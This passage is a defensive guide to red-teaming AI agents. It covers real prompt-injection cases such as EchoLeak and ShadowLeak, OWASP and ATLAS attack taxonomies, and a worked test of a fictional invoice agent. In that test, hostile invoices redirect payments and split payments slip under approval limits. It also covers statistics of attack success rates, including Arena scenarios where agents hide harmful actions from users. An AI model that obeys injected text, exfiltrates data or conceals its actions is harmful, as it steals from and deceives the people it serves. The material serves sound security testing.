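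EchoLeak was new because it needed no click from the user. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection stole data from a production system, but that seems too strong. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and ended with private data in a web address, but the user had to click a link.

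They also suggest that strictly separating outside text from the user's own material could have blocked the attack. One of their methods is to tag outside content and tell the model never to obey it. This looks like another weak fix, because in Ye and colleagues' experiments the style of a text influenced the model more than its label did. Preventing the chat window from loading any address written by the model would have stopped the automatic leak, however the attacker phrased the email. Amazon took a similar approach to a related flaw in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

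That repair wouldn't have helped with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that researchers reported in June 2025. The agent had access to a user's Gmail account and could browse the web. The attack used invisible instructions in an email to make the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing, because the agent made the request from OpenAI's servers. The control has to be on the agent's own browsing tool, which could, for example, refuse unfamiliar addresses once private mail is in the agent's input. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. This too was a demonstration by researchers, with no evidence of a campaign against users.

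### What the lists cover

Two public lists give these attacks standard names. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. It was published in December 2025, though OWASP calls it the 2026 edition. The other list, ATLAS, is larger and changes more often. The table uses the July 2026 release of ATLAS and omits the "AML." prefix from its technique numbers.

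| Attack class | OWASP agentic list | Closest ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked goal | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | T0051.001 Indirect prompt injection; T0099 AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning |
| Misused tools and excessive permissions | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation; T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Hostile tools | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning; T0109 AI Supply Chain Rug Pull |
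| Poisoned memory or documents | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | T0080.000 Memory; T0070 RAG Poisoning |
| False trust between agents | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Partial matches: T0061 LLM Prompt Self-Replication; T0080.001 Thread |
| Ordinary flaws | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution; ASI03 for missing authorisation | T0049 Exploit Public-Facing Application; T0077 LLM Response Rendering |

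Three OWASP entries have no row of their own. Cascading Failures (ASI08) describes how an attack spreads, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) describes how it gets past a person. Both could be part of the chain that began with the price list. Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers agents that cause harm through their own misaligned behaviour, with no outsider involved.

A list is most useful as a check on coverage. The tester marks each entry "tested", "not tested" or "does not apply", and gives a reason. ASI07 doesn't apply if the email assistant works alone, but somebody who sees the entry will know to reconsider it when the company adds a payments agent. The names also help a developer see that two reports describe the same fault. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends ATLAS because it found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

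The same attack name can mean different things in different sources. In Damn Vulnerable MCP Server, "tool shadowing" means that a malicious tool replaces a trusted one with the same name, whereas MITRE uses it for a definition that changes how the agent uses another tool. Category numbers can also be ambiguous without an edition. Reddy and Gujral map EchoLeak to the 2023 edition of OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, but cite the 2025 edition elsewhere in the same paper. A finding should therefore describe the fault in a sentence, then give the number and edition.

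ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in research, and ranks "demonstrated" and "realized" above it. In the July 2026 data, tool poisoning is "realized", indirect prompt injection is "demonstrated" and poisoning the data that a tool reads is only "feasible". A team shouldn't use these grades to decide what to skip, because a hostile invoice in a shared folder could count as either indirect prompt injection or poisoned tool data, and the risk to the company is the same.

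Attacks that combine several weaknesses are harder to fit into a list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak under Agent Goal Hijack, but Reddy and Gujral needed several categories from two OWASP lists to describe its steps. A team that tested each category separately might decide that the injection was unlikely, that reading the employee's files was the product's purpose, and that loading images was harmless, and so release a product that leaks data.

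Drawing the whole attack helps a tester see how its steps connect. When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, it matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and mapped how one led to another. It used this map to identify chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on, which are good places for a control. A tester can draw a similar map for the email assistant before attacking it, tracing paths from each place where an outsider can put text to each tool that can do damage.

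General lists like ATLAS and the OWASP list also can't include a company's own rules, such as changing a supplier's bank details only after a phone call or requiring two people to approve a payment above a certain amount. An agent that breaks such a rule may produce a trace with no sign of an attack and no failed permission check. The accounts staff know these rules, so the tester should talk to them before choosing which attacks to try.

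## Testing a working agent, from permission to retest

Testing a working agent starts with written permission. The tester then maps the agent, picks a few attacks and shows what harm they could do without causing it. The test ends when the tester has repeated the successful attacks on the repaired version. Starting with the tool that could do the most damage is usually better than starting with the model, because one direct call to that tool may make many attacks on the model unnecessary.

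A fictional company's accounts department uses an agent to process invoices. Suppliers email their invoices as PDFs to a public address. The agent reads each one, looks up the sender in a supplier database and schedules a payment. It also keeps notes on suppliers, such as "often sends duplicates", and reads them when the next invoice arrives. Payments of $5,000 or more need a manager's approval, while smaller ones go out automatically at six in the evening.

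### Who has to agree

The company's finance director can authorise attacks on the agent, but not on everything the agent uses. The agent relies on a provider to run the model, another vendor's service to convert the PDFs to text, and a bank to make the payments, all of which have other customers.

The model provider's terms may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, and its automatic checks can't distinguish a hired tester from an attacker. The tester should describe the planned attacks to the provider and ask for a written answer. Running the attacks from a separate account makes it less likely that a suspension will interrupt work on the company's real invoices. The tester needs the PDF vendor's consent to send malformed files, which could crash a service that other companies share, and should otherwise send only ordinary PDFs. The company can keep the bank out of the test by holding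 every test payment in its own queue.

The database may also hold personal details of suppliers and employees, and asking hundreds of them for consent is impractical. Testing with invented suppliers avoids most of this problem. If a run on the live agent could still bring up a real record, the company's legal staff should decide beforehand what the tester may keep and for how long.

For the invoice agent, the written permission might contain these terms:

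- The tester may attack a test copy for two weeks, then make one supervised run on the live agent.
- The tester may email invoices, call the agent's tools directly and edit the records of test suppliers.
- The tester may not contact real suppliers, deceive staff, overload a service or attack the model provider, the PDF vendor or the bank.
- The company supplies two invented suppliers, one employee login and a bank account that it owns.
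- The test stops if a real supplier's data appears in a trace, a payment goes outside the test accounts, or the agent connects to an unlisted address.
- Model charges may not exceed $400, and live payments may not exceed $2 in total.
- The finance director and a named engineer can each stop the test, and the engineer can cancel the evening's payments.

In OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), terms like these are rules of engagement, which also include emergency procedures and a way to undo changes. The guide also calls for "deconfliction", which means ensuring that the right people can distinguish the test from a real attack. Security staff who don't know about the test may spend a night investigating a $1 payment, but if they all know, the test can't show whether they would have noticed it. Telling one manager on each shift is a reasonable compromise.

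### Safe harbour for people without a contract

An independent researcher has no signed permission and may have to rely on a safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow stated rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI researchers need both a legal safe harbour, which protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts. Without the technical one, a provider could still hinder the research by closing the researcher's account.

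Protection in the United States is patchy. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. This policy isn't law, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so a researcher who studies offensive output has a weaker claim to its protection than one who redirects a test payment. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have let researchers get around technical protections to study bias and other harmful output.

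Companies can offer testers more protection than the law requires. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published safe-harbour terms for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing of its own AI systems as authorised.

None of this gives anyone a general right to attack an agent. A company can authorise tests only of systems it controls, so a model provider's safe harbour doesn't cover an attack on someone else's invoice agent that uses the provider's model. Researchers should read the current terms before starting, save a dated copy and ask about anything unclear. If they get no answer, they can build a copy of the agent and attack that, though the model provider's terms still apply.

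### Mapping the invoice agent

A developer's diagram may be out of date. The tester can make a more reliable map from the tool definitions that the model receives, the permission settings and the traces of ten ordinary invoices. For the invoice agent, the tester records the following:

- Anyone who knows the address can send an invoice. The converter passes all of its text to the model, including text too small for a person to read.
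- The supplier lookup returns names, bank accounts and payment terms for any supplier.
- The model writes the supplier notes, and the harness loads them for later invoices without any check.
- The payment tool accepts a supplier, an amount, a date, a reference and a bank account number, all from the model.
- The approval screen shows the manager a summary that the model wrote.

The tester also finds that the agent's service account can edit supplier records, although none of the agent's tools does this. The accounts staff say they always phone a supplier before changing its bank details, but nobody built that rule into the agent.

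The tester next draws the trust boundaries. A stranger's text crosses one when the harness adds an invoice to the model's input, and can cross another when the harness loads a note from an earlier invoice. The model's request crosses a boundary when it reaches the payment tool, where the only check is the $5,000 limit. The summary on the approval screen also crosses one, because a manager may trust it more than the invoice behind it.

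### Ranking the attacks

A useful attack hypothesis specifies what the outsider controls, what goes wrong and which missing check allows it. For example, the tester could propose that anyone who emails an invoice can choose which bank account gets the money, because the payment tool doesn't check the account number against the database.

The tester ranks the hypotheses by harm, then moves down any that need something an outsider probably can't get. The table shows the result for the invoice agent.

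| Rank | Hypothesis | What the outsider controls | Harm if true | Cheapest decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent pays the account printed on an invoice instead of the one on file | The whole invoice | Theft of just under $5,000 per invoice, without approval | Ask the payment tool directly to pay an account that isn't on file |
| 2 | Several small invoices avoid the approval that one large invoice would need | The number of invoices and their amounts | A much larger total theft | Schedule three payments of $4,900 to one test supplier on the same day |
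| 3 | A misleading summary persuades a manager to approve a payment to the wrong account | The invoice, but not the manager | Theft of a larger sum in one payment | Check whether the approval screen shows the account that will receive the money |
| 4 | A note from one invoice changes a later payment | The first invoice, but not the timing of the next | Repeated errors that are hard to trace | Write a false note by hand, then process an ordinary invoice |
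| 5 | A payment reference reveals another supplier's data to the recipient | The invoice, if the outsider also receives the payment | A leak of a few characters per payment | Ask the payment tool to accept a second test supplier's account number as a reference |
| 6 | The PDF converter alters genuine invoices | Nothing, without first breaking into the vendor | Theft from any invoice | Ask the vendor for evidence of its own security tests |

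An altered converter could do more harm than a leaking payment reference, but it ranks last because an outsider would first have to break into another company, which the tester has no permission to try.

If the tester scored each hypothesis by multiplying harm by likelihood, the likelihoods would mostly be guesses about how the model will respond, which could change with its next version. The tester can much more easily establish that strangers can write invoices and that the payment tool accepts account numbers.

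### From a direct call to a proven theft

The tester first uses the agent's credentials in the test copy to call the payment tool and request a payment to a test supplier at an account that isn't on file, which takes about a minute. The tool accepts the account number. If it had rejected the number, no wording on an invoice could have redirected a payment by this route, and the tester could have moved on to the next hypothesis.

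This proves that nothing after the model will stop the theft. The tester still has to show that an outsider can get the model to make the request.

The tester prepares two invoices that differ only in the bank account number, one with the account on file and the other with a new account. The tester runs each invoice 20 times, restoring the test copy to the same state before every run. When the invoice has the account on file, the agent pays that account in all 20 runs. When it has the new account, the agent pays the new account in seven runs, pays the account on file in nine, and asks a person about the mismatch in four.

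The next version of the invoice adds one sentence saying the supplier has changed banks, and the money goes to the new account in 12 of 20 runs. The sentence probably helps, but a difference of five runs could be chance, so the tester shouldn't claim more without further runs. If the tester had also changed the supplier and the amount, it would have been hard to tell which change caused even a large difference.

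Each test payment must be easy to identify and cancel, so it has a unique reference and a payment date 30 days away. It goes to the account that the company owns. The amount is $4,900, because a smaller payment wouldn't prove that the tool accepts one just below the approval limit. The record in the payment queue proves that the attack worked, regardless of what the agent reports.

The live agent might still have a check that the test copy lacks. The tester therefore sends it one invoice for $1.37 from an invented supplier. The invoice lists an account that the company owns but hasn't put on file. An engineer watches the run and cancels the payment before six o'clock. If the agent uses the account on file, the result is inconclusive, because the test copy did the same in many runs. The tester may be able to avoid the live run by confirming that the live agent and the test copy use the same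 payment code and settings.

The payment tool also accepts three payments of $4,900 to one supplier on the same day. The approval limit therefore applies to each payment but not to the total, and an outsider could steal $14,700 without any manager seeing the payments.

### Where the guides agree and differ

The main guides agree that a tester should define the scope first, test the whole system and report the results to people who can act on them. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* follows much the same order as the invoice test, starting with objectives, then how the system works, then the threats to it. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, groups the work into three processes.

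The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) comes closest to what the invoice tester needs. It covers full workflows and the connections between agents, with test requirements, steps and example prompts. An independent summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists the guide's 12 threat categories. One category tests whether the human check still works, and another whether investigators can trace an action to its cause.

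A third category covers "blast radius", or how far the damage from a compromised agent can spread. The tester uses the agent's credentials to try to reach connected systems. On the invoice agent, this test would expose the unnecessary permission to edit supplier records. A tester who only sent invoices might never find that permission, because no tool uses it yet.

Huang (2025), the guide's lead author, puts threat modelling, risk ranking and detailed repair plans outside its scope. A team using only the guide would have plenty of tests but little help in deciding to start with the payment tool. However, the independent summary includes severity ranking and repair strategies in the guide's four phases, so the guide's scope isn't entirely clear.

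OWASP's guide covers more of the process, including threat modelling, scoping by risk, remediation and a report on the retest. It also covers bias, toxic language and misinformation, which matter more for a public chatbot than for an agent that pays invoices.

OWASP divides the tests into four phases: the model alone, the guardrails and documents around it, the complete system, and the people and other agents that interact with it. It argues that testing the model lets testers find and fix many problems early. Testing the model makes sense for a company choosing one, but the invoice tester would learn more from calling the payment tool than from trying to jailbreak the model. OWASP doesn't require teams to follow the phases in order, and it accepts that some system tests work better without the model.

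Its checklists contain well over 100 items, including one on patterns in power consumption. A tester with two weeks to protect supplier payments can safely skip that one. The checklists are more useful after the tester has ranked the hypotheses, to find anything missing from the ranking.

In January 2025, Microsoft's red team published eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people use it, which supports starting with the payments. The team also found that attackers often don't need sophisticated mathematical methods, and that AI products still have ordinary security flaws. It distinguishes red teaming from running safety benchmarks because a fixed benchmark can miss harms that are new or specific to one product.

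Microsoft (2026) has since added seven categories to its list of ways agents fail, after 12 months of testing deployed agents. The original list already included ways around human approval, so the invoice tester would have had reason to check the approval screen. A test plan copied from last year may lack the new categories, so it is worth checking which edition it uses.

OWASP also has a newer manual, which OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* describes as an eight-phase methodology. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, testers map the system before attacking it, then check whether a compromise lasts beyond one session and how far the damage extends. The manual also pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, which the invoice test would otherwise lack. An alert for any payment to an account not on file would be simple to write and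 would help even before the repair is ready.

The manual was still open for public comment in July 2026. One of its early steps is to work out which model a system uses, for instance from the way it refuses requests. This is useful for simulating an outsider, but the invoice tester can save time by asking the developer.

### A finding that someone can repair

OWASP recommends that every finding include the test case, the evidence, the impact and specific advice on repair. Findings about agents also need version numbers and a count of successes and attempts. The tester's main finding could look like this:

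| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An outsider can redirect payments of less than $5,000 by emailing an invoice |
| Precondition | The outsider knows the invoice address and the name of an approved supplier |
| Versions | Agent release 3.2, payment tool 1.8, the dated version of the model and the instructions of 14 September |
| Trace | In run 11, the agent read the invoice, received the correct account from the supplier lookup, then asked the payment tool to pay the account on the invoice. The tool accepted |
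| Reproduction | 7 of 20 runs with a new account on the invoice; 0 of 20 with the account on file |
| Consequence | The queue held a marked payment of $4,900 to a test account, with no request for approval |
| Root cause | The payment tool takes the account number from the model and doesn't compare it with the supplier database |
| Repair | Remove the account number from the tool's inputs and have the payment service read it from the database |
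| Retest | The tool rejected a direct call that included an account number. None of 20 hostile invoices redirected a payment, and the agent paid all 20 ordinary invoices correctly |

The trace of run 11 shows that the agent had the right account from the supplier lookup but still asked the tool to pay the wrong one from the invoice. This rules out the simpler explanation that the lookup failed and left the agent with only the invoice account.

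The root cause is in the payment tool, even though the model chose the wrong account. A new model might make that mistake less often, but the tool would still accept the wrong account. After the repair, the tool will send the money to the account on file, whatever bank details the model takes from the invoice.

The retest has to cover the tool, the attack and the agent's ordinary work. Calling the tool directly gives the best evidence that the repair works, because the result doesn't depend on the model. The 20 hostile invoices test for other ways to cause the same harm, and the 20 ordinary ones test whether the agent can still pay suppliers.

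The finding should also list the risks that remain after the repair. A dishonest supplier with an approved account could still send an inflated invoice, and several small invoices could still avoid approval. A daily limit for each supplier would reduce both risks, but it is a separate repair, so it needs its own finding and retest.

### Severity when an attack works only sometimes

An attack with a 35% success rate is more than a third as serious as one that always works if an outsider can try it repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently at that rate, an outsider who sends five invoices has about an 88% chance of at least one success. Even at a 2% success rate, 50 invoices would give about a 64% chance.

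The tester should therefore start by rating the flaw as if the attack always worked, and lower the severity only if something limits the number of attempts, such as a rule that sends every mismatched invoice to a person and blocks the sender. It isn't enough that the agent usually chooses the right account. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but later attempts may be less likely to succeed if the agent remembers a suspicious supplier after the first failure.

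OWASP suggests four severity levels: critical, high, medium and low. "Critical" is for immediate safety or security risks that need attention at once. The redirected payment is critical while the live agent has the flaw, because a stranger can steal money now and try again later. If the company turns off automatic payments and managers can see the account number before they approve anything, the finding could drop to medium until the repair is ready.

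Reports should give the success rate separately from the severity. A new model may change the rate, and the company can then update it without reassessing how serious a stolen payment is. OWASP says one successful prompt injection may be enough to indicate a vulnerability, but it advises further attempts to see whether testers can reproduce it. Testers should still report a theft that worked only once in 20 runs, and include that count.

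### Telling the people who share the fault

The company owns the payment tool, so it can repair the tool without telling anyone outside. But suppose the tester finds a document layout that makes a widely used model treat an invoice as the user's own request far more often than usual. Other agents that read documents with that model may have the same weakness.

To find out, the tester can build a small agent with the same model and one harmless tool, then give it a different kind of document in the same layout. If the effect disappears, the fault may be in the invoice agent's instructions. If it remains, the tester has a much stronger case for sending the model provider a report, along with the model's version, the number of attempts and the shortest example that reproduces the effect.

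The report should go through the provider's private security channel. The tester and provider can then agree on a publication date. The published account should give other companies enough information to restrict their agents, but they don't need a working attack. If several providers' models share the fault, a coordination body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help the tester reach all the providers.

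The company shouldn't wait for the provider before reducing its own agent's permissions, because it can remove an input from its payment tool in an afternoon. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after researchers found it, and changing a model's behaviour may be harder to do and to confirm.

A consultant usually needs the client's consent to tell anyone else about a flaw. It is best to get this consent in the original permission, along with a limit on how long the client may delay a report to the provider, because the client may be less willing to agree just after learning that strangers can steal from it.

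If the tester finds signs that somebody has already redirected a real payment, the test stops and the company's incident staff take over. They may need to tell the bank, the supplier, the police or a regulator well before the tester finishes the report.

### When to test again

A new test is necessary when something changes that an earlier result depended on. The tester can make such changes easier to spot by recording those dependencies with each result.

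If the provider releases a new version of the model, the company should repeat the tests that use the hostile invoices, the false notes and the approval summaries. It doesn't need to repeat the direct calls to the payment tool, because the tool hasn't changed. If a developer edits the payment tool, the company should repeat the direct calls first, then test a smaller set of invoices. If the model's instructions change, the company should run the same tests as for a new model, because one added sentence could change how the agent treats a mismatched account.

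A new tool or data source requires a new map. If the company lets the agent email suppliers about missing details, a leak once limited to a payment reference could now fill a whole email, so a hypothesis that ranked fifth might move close to the top. A higher approval limit increases the severity of a redirected payment, even though the agent's code stays the same.

The company can run a few hostile and ordinary invoices through the test copy every week to catch changes made by others, such as an update to the PDF vendor's converter. Similarly, NeuralTrust describes turning successful attacks into regression tests that run automatically whenever developers change the code. These tests are inexpensive and should catch the return of an old flaw, but they won't find a new kind of attack. A person still needs to go back to the map to look for those, perhaps once a year and after any major change.

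### Mistakes that waste a test

A common mistake is to report bad text as a breach. If the tester gets the invoice agent to insult a supplier in its notes, the text is embarrassing, but it gives an outsider no money, data or access. Text can be a breach when it reaches someone who shouldn't have it, for example when a payment reference contains another supplier's account number. The tester should ask what the outsider can do now that they couldn't do before.

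Another mistake is to test the model without its tools. A tester might paste an invoice into a chat window and ask which account the model would pay. This is a poor test of the agent, which has different instructions, notes from earlier invoices and a supplier lookup that returns the correct account. Automated tools such as PyRIT can encourage this mistake. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) notes that PyRIT doesn't natively model an agent's permissions or run its tools.

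Such a test would also miss ordinary flaws in the software around the model. The consultancy Milliman describes a February 2026 breach of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, in which an attacking agent used plain SQL injection. The flaw was in a database query, so better refusals from Lilli's model wouldn't have fixed it. Milliman reports that the agent took 46.5 million chat messages and the credentials of 57,000 users.

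Developers often make the last mistake, which is to block a phrase instead of removing a permission. After reading the finding, a developer might add a filter for "new bank details". The tester's original invoice had no such phrase, only a different account number, so the filter wouldn't stop even the attack in the report. Milliman also summarises a test in which the AI security company DeepKeep got past an agent's guardrail in almost every category of OWASP's taxonomy. The guardrail relied on a single topic check.

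Milliman concludes that agents need guardrails at several points. More filters might help the invoice agent too, but leaving the account number among the payment tool's inputs would still be unsafe.

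## Measuring how often an attack succeeds

A single redirected payment is enough to prove that the invoice agent has a flaw, but a single failed attempt proves very little, because an attack that works 30% of the time still fails on most first tries. A tester has to repeat the attack to find out how often it works, or whether a repair has made it less likely to succeed. The measured success rate also depends heavily on what the tester counts as an attempt and as a success.

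A single success shows that an attack can work, even if it fails next time. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof". In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Many failed even against the model they had originally beaten. Selection probably explains some of this. A tester who drafts 20 invoices, runs each once and keeps the one that worked may have kept a mediocre invoice that worked by chance. The tester should still report that success, but should calculate the success rate from new runs of the same invoice.

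If an attack fails in all of n independent attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 20 failures the bound is 13.9%, which means that an attack with that success rate would still fail 20 times in a row 5% of the time. After 300 straight failures the bound is 1.0%. The 20 hostile invoices that failed in the retest of the payment tool could not, on their own, rule out an attack that succeeds about one time in eight. The bound doesn't cover attacks the tester didn't try.

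### What counts as an attempt

The tester should write down four definitions before the first run. For the invoice agent, they could be:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attempt | The agent processes one hostile invoice, starting from a freshly restored test copy |
| Denominator | Every attempt in which the agent received the invoice text, including runs that crashed afterwards |
| Success | The payment queue holds a payment to an account that isn't on file |
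| Attacker's knowledge | The invoice address and one approved supplier's name, but not the agent's instructions or traces |

The Arena results show how much the choice of denominator affects the success rate. Participants could try an attack in a chat, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is therefore 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission. The per-submission rate covers only attacks that participants had already watched and thought worth submitting. The published rates use chats, which are closer to what an attacker achieves per try, but they count about 204,000 chats that nobody submitted as failures.

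The result also depends on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. In Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The fall is about three attempts in 8,000, so it is weak evidence that the safeguard helped.

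The success condition can exclude attacks that a victim would count as successful. In most Arena scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts but met both conditions in only 8.5%.

Arena participants could also see the conversation in which their text would appear, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. An outsider emailing an invoice would know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. An outsider could send a second invoice after seeing what happened to the first.

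Comparing attacks by success rate is misleading when one gets more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, but had given the new one 392 tries at each harmful request and the older one a single try. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova's team then sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to the old model Llama 2 7B, and 83% of the requests succeeded within 50 tries at a setting that makes responses more random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of tries.

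### Many attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% over 100 attempts and 99% over 1,000. A success rate that looks negligible in a report may therefore fail to protect an agent that accepts email from anyone.

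The assumption that attempts are independent fails when the attacker adapts. An attacker who sees which part of an invoice the agent questioned can change that part, so each failure may improve the next attempt. If it does, p measured on first drafts will be too low for later attempts.

In the January 2025 post by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, attacks written for one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. That model dates from October 2024, but the result is still a useful example because the new attacks were developed on office tasks and also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking settings.

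The formula can also overestimate success, because p varies from one goal to another. If one of ten fraudulent requests works half the time and the other nine never work, the average success rate is 5%. The formula then predicts that 100 attempts at each would achieve over 99% of the goals, but the true figure is 10%. The same happened in CAISI's tests, where five injection tasks averaged 57% success on one attempt and 80% after 25, while the formula gives almost 100% for 25. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

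Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation directly. They make n attempts at each goal, count the successes and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities. If a share S of the goals succumbs within n attempts, they estimate the share within a larger number N as:

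1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many goals have almost no chance of success. For example, if the attack achieves 40% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 70%. In the paper's jailbreak tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points (1.25 in the paper's introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The estimate applies only to the goals, attack, model and judge used to make it, and it still assumes that the attacker doesn't learn between attempts.

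Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that makes small changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the 15th. A tester who ranks attacks by their first attempts could therefore spend their remaining time on the one that does worse over repeated attempts.

A few studies count a goal as achieved only if every attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this rule to measure how reliable a jailbreak is. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83% of the time, while all five succeed 0.2% of the time. The 83% figure is the relevant one for the invoice agent, because a thief needs only one payment.

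### Before and after a repair

Suppose the company can't change the payment tool until next month, so a developer adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to pay only the account on file. The tester runs one hostile invoice 40 times with the old instructions and 40 times with the new ones, alternating between them in case the hosted model changes during the test.

| Instructions | Payments redirected | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
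|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| New | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval for a measured rate p in n attempts is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small counts. For 3 of 40 it would start below zero.

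The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 5 to 39 percentage points, which excludes zero, even though the intervals for the two rates overlap between 18% and 20%. For the new instruction to have made no difference, the first rate would have to be near the bottom of its range and the second near the top of its own, and both errors together are less likely than either alone. The first rate's lower margin and the second's upper margin are each about 12 points. The two intervals would be separate only if the measured rates differed by more than the sum of these margins, 24 points. But independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 17 points, and the measured difference of 22.5 points exceeds that.

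Fisher's exact test leads to the same conclusion. If chance alone divided the 15 successes in all 80 runs between the two sets of instructions, the split would be at least this uneven about 2% of the time. With half as many runs, even a fall from six successes in 20 to one in 20 would give a probability of about 9%, and the tester would need more runs before crediting the instruction with the fall.

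The instruction probably helps, but the finding should stay open. At a 7.5% success rate per invoice, an outsider who sends 20 invoices has about a 79% chance of getting at least one payment redirected, if the attempts are independent. The result also covers only one invoice. If the tester had used ten invoices four times each, runs of the same invoice would tend to have similar outcomes, and intervals calculated as if all 40 runs were independent would usually be too narrow.

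Very small differences in success rate may be due to chance. In Anthropic's computer-use tests of Claude Opus 5 with thinking off, the attack success rate was 0.39% without an added safeguard and 0.43% with it. The difference was one success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic says can't be distinguished from noise.

### Checking actions and judging text

Ordinary code can decide whether most attacks on the invoice agent succeeded by comparing each account in the payment queue with the supplier database. A model judge is more useful when the harm is in the text, such as an approval summary that would mislead a manager. In the Arena, a program checked the agent's actions and a model scored its final answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with scores above 7 counting as a pass. The organisers took that threshold from earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data.

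A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks it labels as failures. Both can differ between two systems even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because it misses more successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second, it measures attack success rates of 46% and 60%, which would lead a buyer to conclude wrongly that the first system was safer.

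Testers can estimate these errors by labelling a sample by hand. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 approval summaries and calls 60 of them misleading, or 6%. Two people then label other summaries until they have 100 misleading ones and 100 accurate ones. The judge recognises 90 of the misleading summaries and 95 of the accurate ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction:

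true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 1.2%, so most of the judge's 60 alarms were probably false. The 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' method is wide, from zero to about 6%, mainly because 100 accurate summaries are too few to measure the judge's specificity precisely. Labelling a larger number of accurate summaries would narrow the interval, but judging another 10,000 summaries would hardly change it.

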